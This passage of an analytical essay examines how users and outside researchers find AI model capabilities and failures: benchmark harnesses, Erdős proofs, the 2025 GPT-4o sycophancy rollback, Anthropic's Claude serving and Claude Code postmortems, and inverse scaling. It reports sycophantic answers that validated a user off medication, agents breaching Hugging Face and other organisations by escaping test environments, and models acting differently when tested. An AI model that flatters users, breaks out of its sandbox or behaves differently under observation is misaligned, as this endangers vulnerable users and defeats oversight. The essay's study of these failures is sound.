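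The scores suggest that Land didn't heavily tailor his system to the puzzles he could see. It got 76.1 per cent on the public puzzles and only about three points less on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, doesn't publish. Land also published his code and his failed experiments. He found, for example, that detailed instructions on how to solve the puzzles made the results worse, because the system considered fewer different ideas.

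This is strong evidence that an outsider could still get much more out of existing models than anyone got by simply asking them. Developers may have been able to do the same. Land's paper dates his result to 3 February 2026. Nine days later, 9to5Google reported that an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent. Google was presumably working on the upgrade well before Land published, so his system probably didn't inspire it.

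Land's record was therefore short-lived, but comparing scores leaves out part of his contribution. While Google sold access to a better model, Land explained how his system worked and what hadn't worked, so another researcher could try his judge on a different kind of problem right away.

### One model, two scores

Seven months later, the developer's own features made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

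With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize uses this harness for all companies' models to make the comparison fair. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost, to the nearest hundred dollars, at each reasoning-effort setting.

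| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

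With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest setting, and every run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. Across the combinations of game and setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with OpenAI's features. Someone who saw only the Standard results could easily have underestimated Astra, concluding that it fails at more than a third of this benchmark and needs a lot of reasoning to do even that well.

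The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do. Readers can't always tell which score they are looking at. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The quotation doesn't mention the harness, but according to ARC Prize's own page, the figure comes from a run with OpenAI's features.

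This suggests that developers have an advantage in elicitation, because they know how they trained the model to use its memory and can design the surrounding software to match. The advantage isn't complete, since outsiders can also use a feature once the company offers it through its API. ARC Prize, an outside organisation, ran both tests itself. But it couldn't see the reasoning that the feature preserved, so it could measure the improvement but couldn't tell exactly what information Astra had kept.

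ARC Prize's staff also found from Astra's notes that the model had made up a compact shorthand for the games, such as "extend8 to3" for a change to a mechanism of colour 8. In a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including one program to find a way through a maze and another to predict the movements of guards. At the highest setting, Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, contrary to ARC Prize's prediction that AI systems would need more exploratory moves than people even when they solved a game.

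### Keeping track of the Erdős problems

Outside mathematicians have also contributed a public record of what AI systems have done and whether it was new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom replied that the site called a problem open if he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted his post.

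GPT-5 had still done something useful, because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. But searching the literature well is a different ability from proving a new theorem. OpenAI had the model and all its logs, but an outsider had to point out which ability GPT-5 had shown, because knowing the site made them better placed to judge.

The mathematician Terence Tao maintains a public list of AI contributions to these problems. He separates new solutions from solutions that AI systems found in the literature and from proofs that they only translated into a formal language. He also warns that people are less likely to report failures than successes, so the list can't give a reliable success rate.

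Users without access to a company's internal models have also obtained new proofs. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, to solve Erdős problem 728. Nat Sothanaphan, who rewrote the resulting Lean proof in ordinary mathematical language, describes problem 728 as the first on Bloom's site that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Barreto chose the problem and ran the systems, but he didn't supply the proof.

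OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October 2026 made individual successes like Barreto's look small. A company can run an unreleased model on hundreds of problems, while an outsider must use a public model and pay for each attempt. But more proofs mean more work for people who can check whether a result is new, whether the formal statement matches the original question and whether the problem was interesting. Outsiders in this field may therefore contribute more by judging AI results than by producing them.

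### How much training is a good prompt worth?

Land added 18.7 percentage points on visual puzzles, and the two harnesses for Astra were 37.2 points apart on games. Because the tasks are different, nobody can tell from these numbers which was the bigger achievement. Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the new technique.

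Let S(C) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power C. If a technique raises this score by Δ points, its compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

S(kC) = S(C) + Δ

Suppose that every tenfold increase in training raises a benchmark score by s points. A prompt that adds Δ points then raises the score as much as multiplying the amount of training by k = 10^(Δ/s). If s is 10, a prompt that adds 7 points has the same effect as about five times as much training.

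Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for techniques such as prompting, tool use, and choosing the best of several answers. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The techniques were usually cheap to develop, and any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe models from 2023 and earlier, and Davidson and colleagues estimated them from other people's results. The estimates are also very sensitive to how quickly scores improve with training. In the example above, if s were 5 instead of 10, the same 7 points would be worth about 25 times as much training. If more training didn't improve the score without the technique, no finite k would be large enough. Gwern notes that this can happen with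 step-by-step prompting, since larger models sometimes score higher with it on tasks where they do no better when asked directly.

A technique also helps less once developers build it into their models. Asking PaLM to write out its steps raised its GSM8K score by 39 points, but a reasoning model already does this, so the same request now adds almost nothing. Large gains are still possible, as the ARC-AGI results show, but it is unknown how much additional training would produce the same gains. Calculating this for Astra would require scores from versions of the model with different amounts of training, and OpenAI hasn't published any.

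Davidson and colleagues' policy conclusion has held up better than their numbers. They concluded that a safety test before a model's release may underestimate what the model will be able to do, if people can greatly improve it afterward. Regulators can't solve this by watching only the companies that train models, because many other people can make the improvements.

### Whether to publish what a model can do

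If a prompt can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training, publishing it might speed up AI development. Some people who worry about the dangers of powerful AI would therefore prefer researchers to keep such findings private. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for generally not publishing its research on improving capabilities.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued that people should share tests, results and descriptions of what AI systems did well and badly, especially for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. He accepted that sharing this information could attract investment and might reveal small improvements in the design of agents, but he still thought it would significantly reduce the risks.

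Christiano had two reasons. First, governments, companies and the public need to understand what AI systems can do in order to respond sensibly, and are likely to react too late if they underestimate those systems. Second, faster progress in agents might not be bad for safety. An agent made from a language model often divides its work into steps that people can read, which makes it easier to supervise than a system whose reasoning is hidden. And if researchers avoid improving agents now, somebody may later make all the easy improvements at once, with a much more powerful model.

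Critics in the discussion that followed doubted the second reason. One expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning across whole tasks than on dividing the work into readable steps. That prediction looks fairly accurate today, since developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding the result. These models still write in words, but Mitchell's warning about unfaithful text applies to them. Companies may also hide the reasoning from outsiders, as OpenAI does with the reasoning that Astra keeps between requests.

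The first reason doesn't depend on the second. Someone can regret faster progress in agents and still want the public to know how capable they are. It is harder to judge whether a particular publication informs the public more than it helps developers. People who defend exploration can't easily claim both that prompting led to reasoning models and that publishing prompts has no effect on development. If the players of AI Dungeon and the researchers at Google had kept quiet, reasoning models might have arrived somewhat later, but probably not much later, because so many people found the same trick independently.

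A researcher can sometimes publish a result without the method. ARC Prize could have reported that Astra scored 99.9 per cent and withheld the harness, and the public would still have learned how capable the model was. But other people couldn't have checked the score or seen that the harness added 37 points. Christiano recognised that information about an agent's design is often hard to separate from the results of testing it.

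Publishing seems the better choice for most findings that outsiders make about released models. Developers have more staff and computing power and better access, so they will probably find a useful technique anyway, while the public may have no other way to learn about it. The argument is much weaker for a method that gives many people a dangerous ability, such as a reliable way to make a public model write working cyberattacks. In that case, the researcher can tell the developer first, then publish that the weakness exists before publishing the instructions.

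## Failures the public found that developers missed

A model's users discover its failures as well as its abilities, and they far outnumber the testers at the company that made it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each person sent only one message a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages would happen about 5,000 times each week.

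In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of three episodes in which users complained about problems the company's tests had missed. The accounts are useful because each company says what it checked beforehand and why the checks failed, but outsiders can confirm only parts of them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure has probability p each time someone uses a model, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

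1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each use, a developer who runs 2,000 tests has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. A million uses will almost certainly produce it, probably about ten times.

The number of users is only part of the public's advantage, because the developer could run more tests. About 300,000 would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing this failure. At Anthropic's list prices, that many prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $7,200 on Opus 5.5, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Someone would still have to spot a handful of bad answers among 300,000, but a developer can often write a program to look for a failure it has already thought of.

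Users also do things that nobody thought to test. The formula assumes that p is the same in the developer's tests and in public use, but the tests may contain no input that triggers the failure. If a fault appears only when someone returns to a conversation after an hour's break, a five-minute test will never find it, however many times the developer runs it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so testing can miss failures that occur in ordinary use.

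Someone who encounters a failure also has to recognise and report it. If the failure occurs in a fraction p of uses, and a fraction r of occurrences leads to a report, the chance of at least one report in n uses is 1 − (1 − pr)^n. For a failure that occurs about once in 100,000 uses and is reported once in 100 occurrences, the chance of a report in a million uses is about 10 per cent, although the failure itself has almost certainly occurred. If users also complain about one response in 1,000 for other reasons, that report will arrive among roughly 1,000 others.

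How soon people notice a drop in a model's quality depends partly on how they use it. A Reddit commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a drop is obvious to someone working with the model directly, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some conversations that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour of conversation,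 ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger from God.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

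Before the release, the new model had generally done well on OpenAI's sets of test prompts. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over their impressions and released the update.

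OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although the company had published guidelines against it and its staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic had also documented the risk in a 2023 study, cited by Georgetown Law, which found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincing answer that confirmed a user's misconception over a more accurate one.

Users noticed this failure within days, so it was probably too common for rarity to explain why developers missed it. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured whether people liked the answers. If 55 per cent of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering model will win a majority about 82 per cent of the time in a test with 100 comparisons, and practically always in a test with 10,000.

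Public feedback had helped cause the problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI used people's immediate reactions both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the same bias could affect both.

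Users' written reports were more informative than their ratings. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked an answer, while a posted conversation lets other people judge what the model said. For example, a user may rate an answer highly because it calls them a genius for their business idea, but other people who read the conversation can see that the idea is bad.

The episode is strong evidence that exploration is useful, since unstructured conversations with the model gave a better warning than the formal tests did. It is weaker evidence that outsiders had to do the exploring, because some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed a problem and were overruled. OpenAI has since promised to treat such concerns as a possible reason to block a release, to test for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early.

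Outsiders clearly added many public examples. OpenAI was monitoring both internal signals and user feedback that weekend, and it doesn't say which persuaded it to withdraw the update. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

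In early August 2025, some Claude users began to report worse answers. By the end of the month, Anthropic had received enough complaints to open an investigation. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, all in the systems that run the models for customers, and the trained models themselves had not changed.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers accidentally increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

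A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was harder to diagnose. Claude's software draws each token from a list of the most probable ones, and it used a fast approximate method to make that list. Under certain conditions the method returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be left out. Anthropic had noticed a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the fault in the approximate method.

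The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, so a user who repeated a prompt to check a bad answer might wrongly conclude that there was no problem. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It later noticed users' reports of similar trouble with Claude Opus 3 and reversed the change there on 12 September. Here, the company had already found the fault, and users helped show how far it extended.

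These figures show how a test can include a failure without detecting it. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, a test that sends 500 requests through the live service has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But a misrouted request still gets an answer, which may be only somewhat worse than usual. Suppose Claude normally solves 70 per cent of the test's tasks and the wrong server halves that rate. The average score then falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score on 500 tasks by about two points in either direction. In the worst hour the score would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is easier to notice, but only if someone ran the test during that hour.

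Anthropic gives a similar explanation, saying that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped hide the damage. It planned to start testing the live service continuously.

The formula also assumes that uses are independent, which was not true here. Once Anthropic's system had sent a request to a wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-up requests there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. An unlucky user could get one poor answer after another while a colleague saw nothing unusual. The unlucky user's experience was better evidence of a fault than the average score, but anyone comparing the two users' reports would have found them contradictory.

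This partly explains why Anthropic took weeks to act on the complaints. It says that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that it didn't immediately connect a surge of them on 29 August with that day's change to its servers. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Developers may therefore depend on users to identify the relevant conversations, even when they hold millions of records.

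The case is better evidence for observing commercial products from outside than for studying models in general. Nobody could have found these faults by training a small model or examining Claude's weights, because the weights were fine. The case also illustrates the credit assignment problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe, since users could tell that the answers were worse but not which part of the system was responsible. Anthropic felt it necessary to state that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

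### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes. These affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so anyone who had tested the same models through the API, as researchers usually do, would have found nothing wrong.

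| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | 26 March | 10 April | No sign of the bug in code reviews or tests |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

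Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. It knew the results would be slightly worse and told users about the change in a message inside the program. The users' complaints showed that Anthropic had misjudged what they wanted, which is a different kind of mistake from missing an effect entirely in its tests.

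A bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in Claude Code is a much better example of a missed failure. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning so that the model can see why it made each change to a program. Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session resume faster, but the bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

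Anthropic's employees use Claude Code themselves, but two unrelated differences in their internal version made the bug hard for them to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment. The other was a change in how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Even ten times as many employees using that version might have missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get.

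Anthropic had instructed Claude in its system prompt to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final response. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction to keep answers short had lowered performance by 3 per cent for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

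A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, and the model solves about 70 per cent of the tasks, a tester needs roughly 1,900 separate tasks for each version before the drop is twice as large as its standard error. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce that number. A single user has almost no chance of measuring the drop from everyday work. In this case, the users helped by prompting Anthropic to look again.

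Outsiders who tried to measure the decline got very different results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec found a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another security company, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Veracode's rates hardly differ between old and new models, though Nolan presents them as a sign of trouble at Anthropic. Because the two companies measured different things, we can't tell from their results how bad the decline was.

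Users also had to persuade Anthropic that the problem was real. A week before the postmortem appeared, the Axios article *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people on X, GitHub and Reddit exchanging anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. According to Nolan, Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it hadn't been open with users. It says it began investigating in early March but couldn't reproduce the problems at first.

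Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online, and said they had ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems. This is stronger support for outside observation than anything in OpenAI's account, though Anthropic had just angered its customers and so had a reason to give them generous credit.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of its live service. The 2026 changes were in a different part of the product, and Anthropic's tests again missed the problems. Developers can usually write a test for the last failure, but that test may do little to reveal the next one. OpenAI similarly conceded that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use.

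### The analysis that an AMD director posted

The best-known complaint about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed it on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026, under the title "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that her team had searched months of logs to find the cause of the problems.

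Someone other than Laurenzo seems to have written the analysis, though the press generally credited it to her. benvanik (2026) published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced the text from his data. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter who linked to benvanik's account said he was the report's author. The statistics appear to come from one engineer's work, though Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, as TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports.

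The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. A tool call is a single action by the model, such as reading or editing a file. According to the analysis, Claude was reasoning less and had therefore stopped examining code properly before changing it.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
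| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

This is a big improvement on saying that Claude feels worse. A programmer can understand why editing an unread file is risky, and anyone who has kept their own logs can count the same things. But the comparison has serious weaknesses, some visible in the analysis itself.

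The engineer changed how he worked during the same period. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, and someone supervising ten sessions may give each one less guidance. The percentages also imply that the early period had only about 1,200 edits, against about 14,900 in the later one, so a few unusual tasks could have made the early figures look good.

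The weekly figures make that early period an even less reliable baseline. Claude read 21.8 files for each edit in the week of 26 January, 6.3 the next week and 5.2 the week after, so the steepest fall happened during what the analysis calls the good period. The engineer may have begun with tasks that needed a lot of reading, but the published numbers don't show whether he did.

Another statistic in the analysis is almost meaningless. The engineer wrote a program to detect when Claude tried to stop work early or disown a mistake, and it caught 173 cases in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. But he built the program in response to this behaviour, adding phrases as he came across them. Unless he also ran it on the older logs, it could not have caught anything earlier. The analysis also counts how often he wrote "please" to Claude, which fell by 49 per cent, but this probably reflects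 his mood more than the model's behaviour.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the analysis's main explanation, which linked the decline to a setting that removed Claude's reasoning from the stored logs. He said the setting only hid the reasoning and didn't reduce it. But he named two other changes that could have affected how much Claude reasoned. On 9 February, Anthropic had started letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

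The dates also limit how well Anthropic's later findings support the analysis. InfoQ accepts that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim, but it overstates the match when it calls the reported symptoms closely aligned with all three causes. The logs end on 1 April, two weeks before Anthropic introduced the instruction to keep answers short, and they overlap with the deletion bug for only a week. The lower reasoning effort could explain some of the decline in March, but the fall in February came before any of the three changes. The change of 9 February and the engineer's new way of working could both have contributed to that earlier fall.

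A controlled comparison would have required far less data than 234,760 tool calls and provided more evidence about the cause. One Hacker News commenter asked whether anyone had run the same prompts through both a Claude Code subscription and the API to see whether the amount of reasoning differed. An engineer could also have repeated a few fixed tasks every day with the same settings.

The public argument was still useful. Another commenter told Cherny that the lower default couldn't be the whole explanation, because Claude was rushing to finish even at high effort. Cherny asked for reports from specific sessions, and another user supplied several. The deletion bug was active at the time, so users had good reason to insist that something else was wrong. Anthropic fixed the bug a few days later, but nobody outside the company can tell whether those sessions led to its discovery, because Anthropic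 didn't say in its postmortem which reports did.

### Failures that developers find first

All three accounts concern failures that got past a company's checks, so they are a biased sample. When a developer fixes a fault before release, users never encounter it and rarely hear of it. Suppose a company finds 95 of a model's 100 serious faults and the public finds the other five. Anyone who looked only at publicly known failures would credit users with every discovery, although the company had made nearly all of them.

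Developers' early access and logs help them find faults first. They can compare a new model with earlier versions and, once they know what to look for, search their logs for every instance of a problem. Anthropic discovered the token fault of December 2024 itself, and an outsider could hardly have traced it to a disagreement between calculations at different levels of numerical precision. Developers also need to find some dangers before users do, because users may discover them only after the harm has happened.

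The security incidents of July 2026 show that developers don't always notice failures first, even when their models are still in testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) revealed that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. By contrast, Anthropic itself announced that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

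OpenAI had logs that could have alerted it sooner, but they were no help until someone understood them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was monitoring its own systems, not because it was exploring OpenAI's models, so the incident is better evidence of the value of vigilant third parties than of trying prompts.

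The companies' accounts and the press reports about these cases don't include a count of failures by who found them first. A fair count would need to include the faults that developers fixed before release, which only the developers know about. It would also need a rule for failures that developers and users both helped discover. For example, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before users did, but users described the problem far more clearly. Users complained about Claude Code before Anthropic understood why, but Anthropic had to find the faulty code.

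The balance may also change as developers use better models to check their own work. After the deletion bug, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the changes that had caused it and the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. A reviewer like that could catch many mistakes that users now discover. It would have helped much less with the lower reasoning effort, because the code did what Anthropic intended and customers disliked the result.

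## How long findings last, and what makes a record worth keeping

Papers about language models often include a table comparing several models on a task. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, asks why anyone should care about such tables, since newer models will probably have replaced the ones tested by the time the paper appears. The objection also applies to much exploration. For example, telling a model to think step by step adds little now that many models do so anyway. But researchers have repeated a few well-documented tests on newer models, so we can see which findings lasted.

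### A contest for tasks that larger models did worse

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find exceptions, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which they describe in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples of a task with the correct answers, show that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on it, and explain why the task mattered.

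The organisers took two precautions that many prompting studies omit. They ran the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a quirk of GPT-3. They also had contractors check the submitted answers by answering a sample of questions from each winning task, because larger models would almost certainly do worse on true-or-false questions whose answers had been switched. The contractors agreed with at least 98 per cent of the submitted answers on every winning task.

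The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the criteria for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. In one winning task, Resisting Correction, models had to repeat a sentence with a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. In another, Memo Trap, models had to write a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended differently.

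Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Larger models still did steadily worse on only four tasks. On six, performance fell and then rose again as models grew, and on one it rose throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the first four.

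They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier one and score worse than guessing, while the largest can ignore it and do what the prompt asks.

This seems to support Reiter's objection, though Wei and colleagues warn that the tasks were not solved. The largest PaLM was still near chance on questions containing "not", and on Resisting Correction it did no better than the smallest PaLM. Their result refuted a prediction about larger models, but many of the failures remained. A trend can also reverse for the worse. On a task that required models to ignore instructions hidden in their input, performance improved with size and then declined.

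Models may still have trouble copying text that departs from an expected pattern. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on text where a short block of the letters a and b repeats for 1,000 letters, with some letters flipped at random. But Gemini ran at a low thinking level and Qwen with thinking turned off, so both might do better with more reasoning.

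Wei and colleagues could check the trends quickly because the organisers had released the winning examples, prompts and scoring rules. The contest's conclusions about scale were out of date within months, but its tests remained useful.

### Errors that follow from the training task

McCoy and colleagues, who ran the cipher experiments described earlier, began by reasoning that a system trained to predict text would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

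A shift cipher is such a task, since each coded message has exactly one correct solution. In McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, the prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a proposed solution fits the coded message. The second measures how probable the solution is as text. If the model decoded perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong solution and the second term would not matter. But a model's decoding is a little uncertain, so a wrong solution that sounds natural can score higher than a correct one that sounds odd.

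In one test, the correct solution was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the code alone makes "chanted" nine times as probable as "changed", but the rest of the sentence makes "changed" twenty times as probable as "chanted". The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of "changed", a probability of about 69 per cent.

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97 per cent for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones. On an uncommon cipher, it once produced the opening of the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet* instead of the decoded message.

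McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks and examples are harder for models than others. They expected better prompts to raise the scores, and when they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, accuracy rose but the differences remained. A single working prompt would have disproved a claim that GPT-4 can't decode ciphers.

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test, because OpenAI had trained it to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the preview version on several of the same tasks. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

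GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on rare ones, but this advantage had mostly disappeared in o1. GPT-4 was much worse at forming an acronym from the second letters of a list of words than from the first letters, while o1 scored 99.9 and 100 per cent on the two versions. Scores so close to 100 can make it hard to see a difference in difficulty, though, and o1 used far more tokens on the second letters. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave o1 a harder version of a sorting task, in which all the words began with "i". It was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

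Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the nearest results are from other cipher tests. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded between 0 and 36 per cent of natural texts exactly right with a shift of 12, depending on the test condition. That is better than GPT-4's near-total failure on uncommon shifts, but far from reliable. *CipherBank* (2025) includes a stock American address, "123 Main St, Apt 4B, New York", among its examples of failed decoding. This resembles GPT-4 producing Shakespeare, though a single example proves little. It is still an open question whether the effect survives in the strongest current models, and an outsider could test this cheaply.

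### Why some explanations outlast lists of errors

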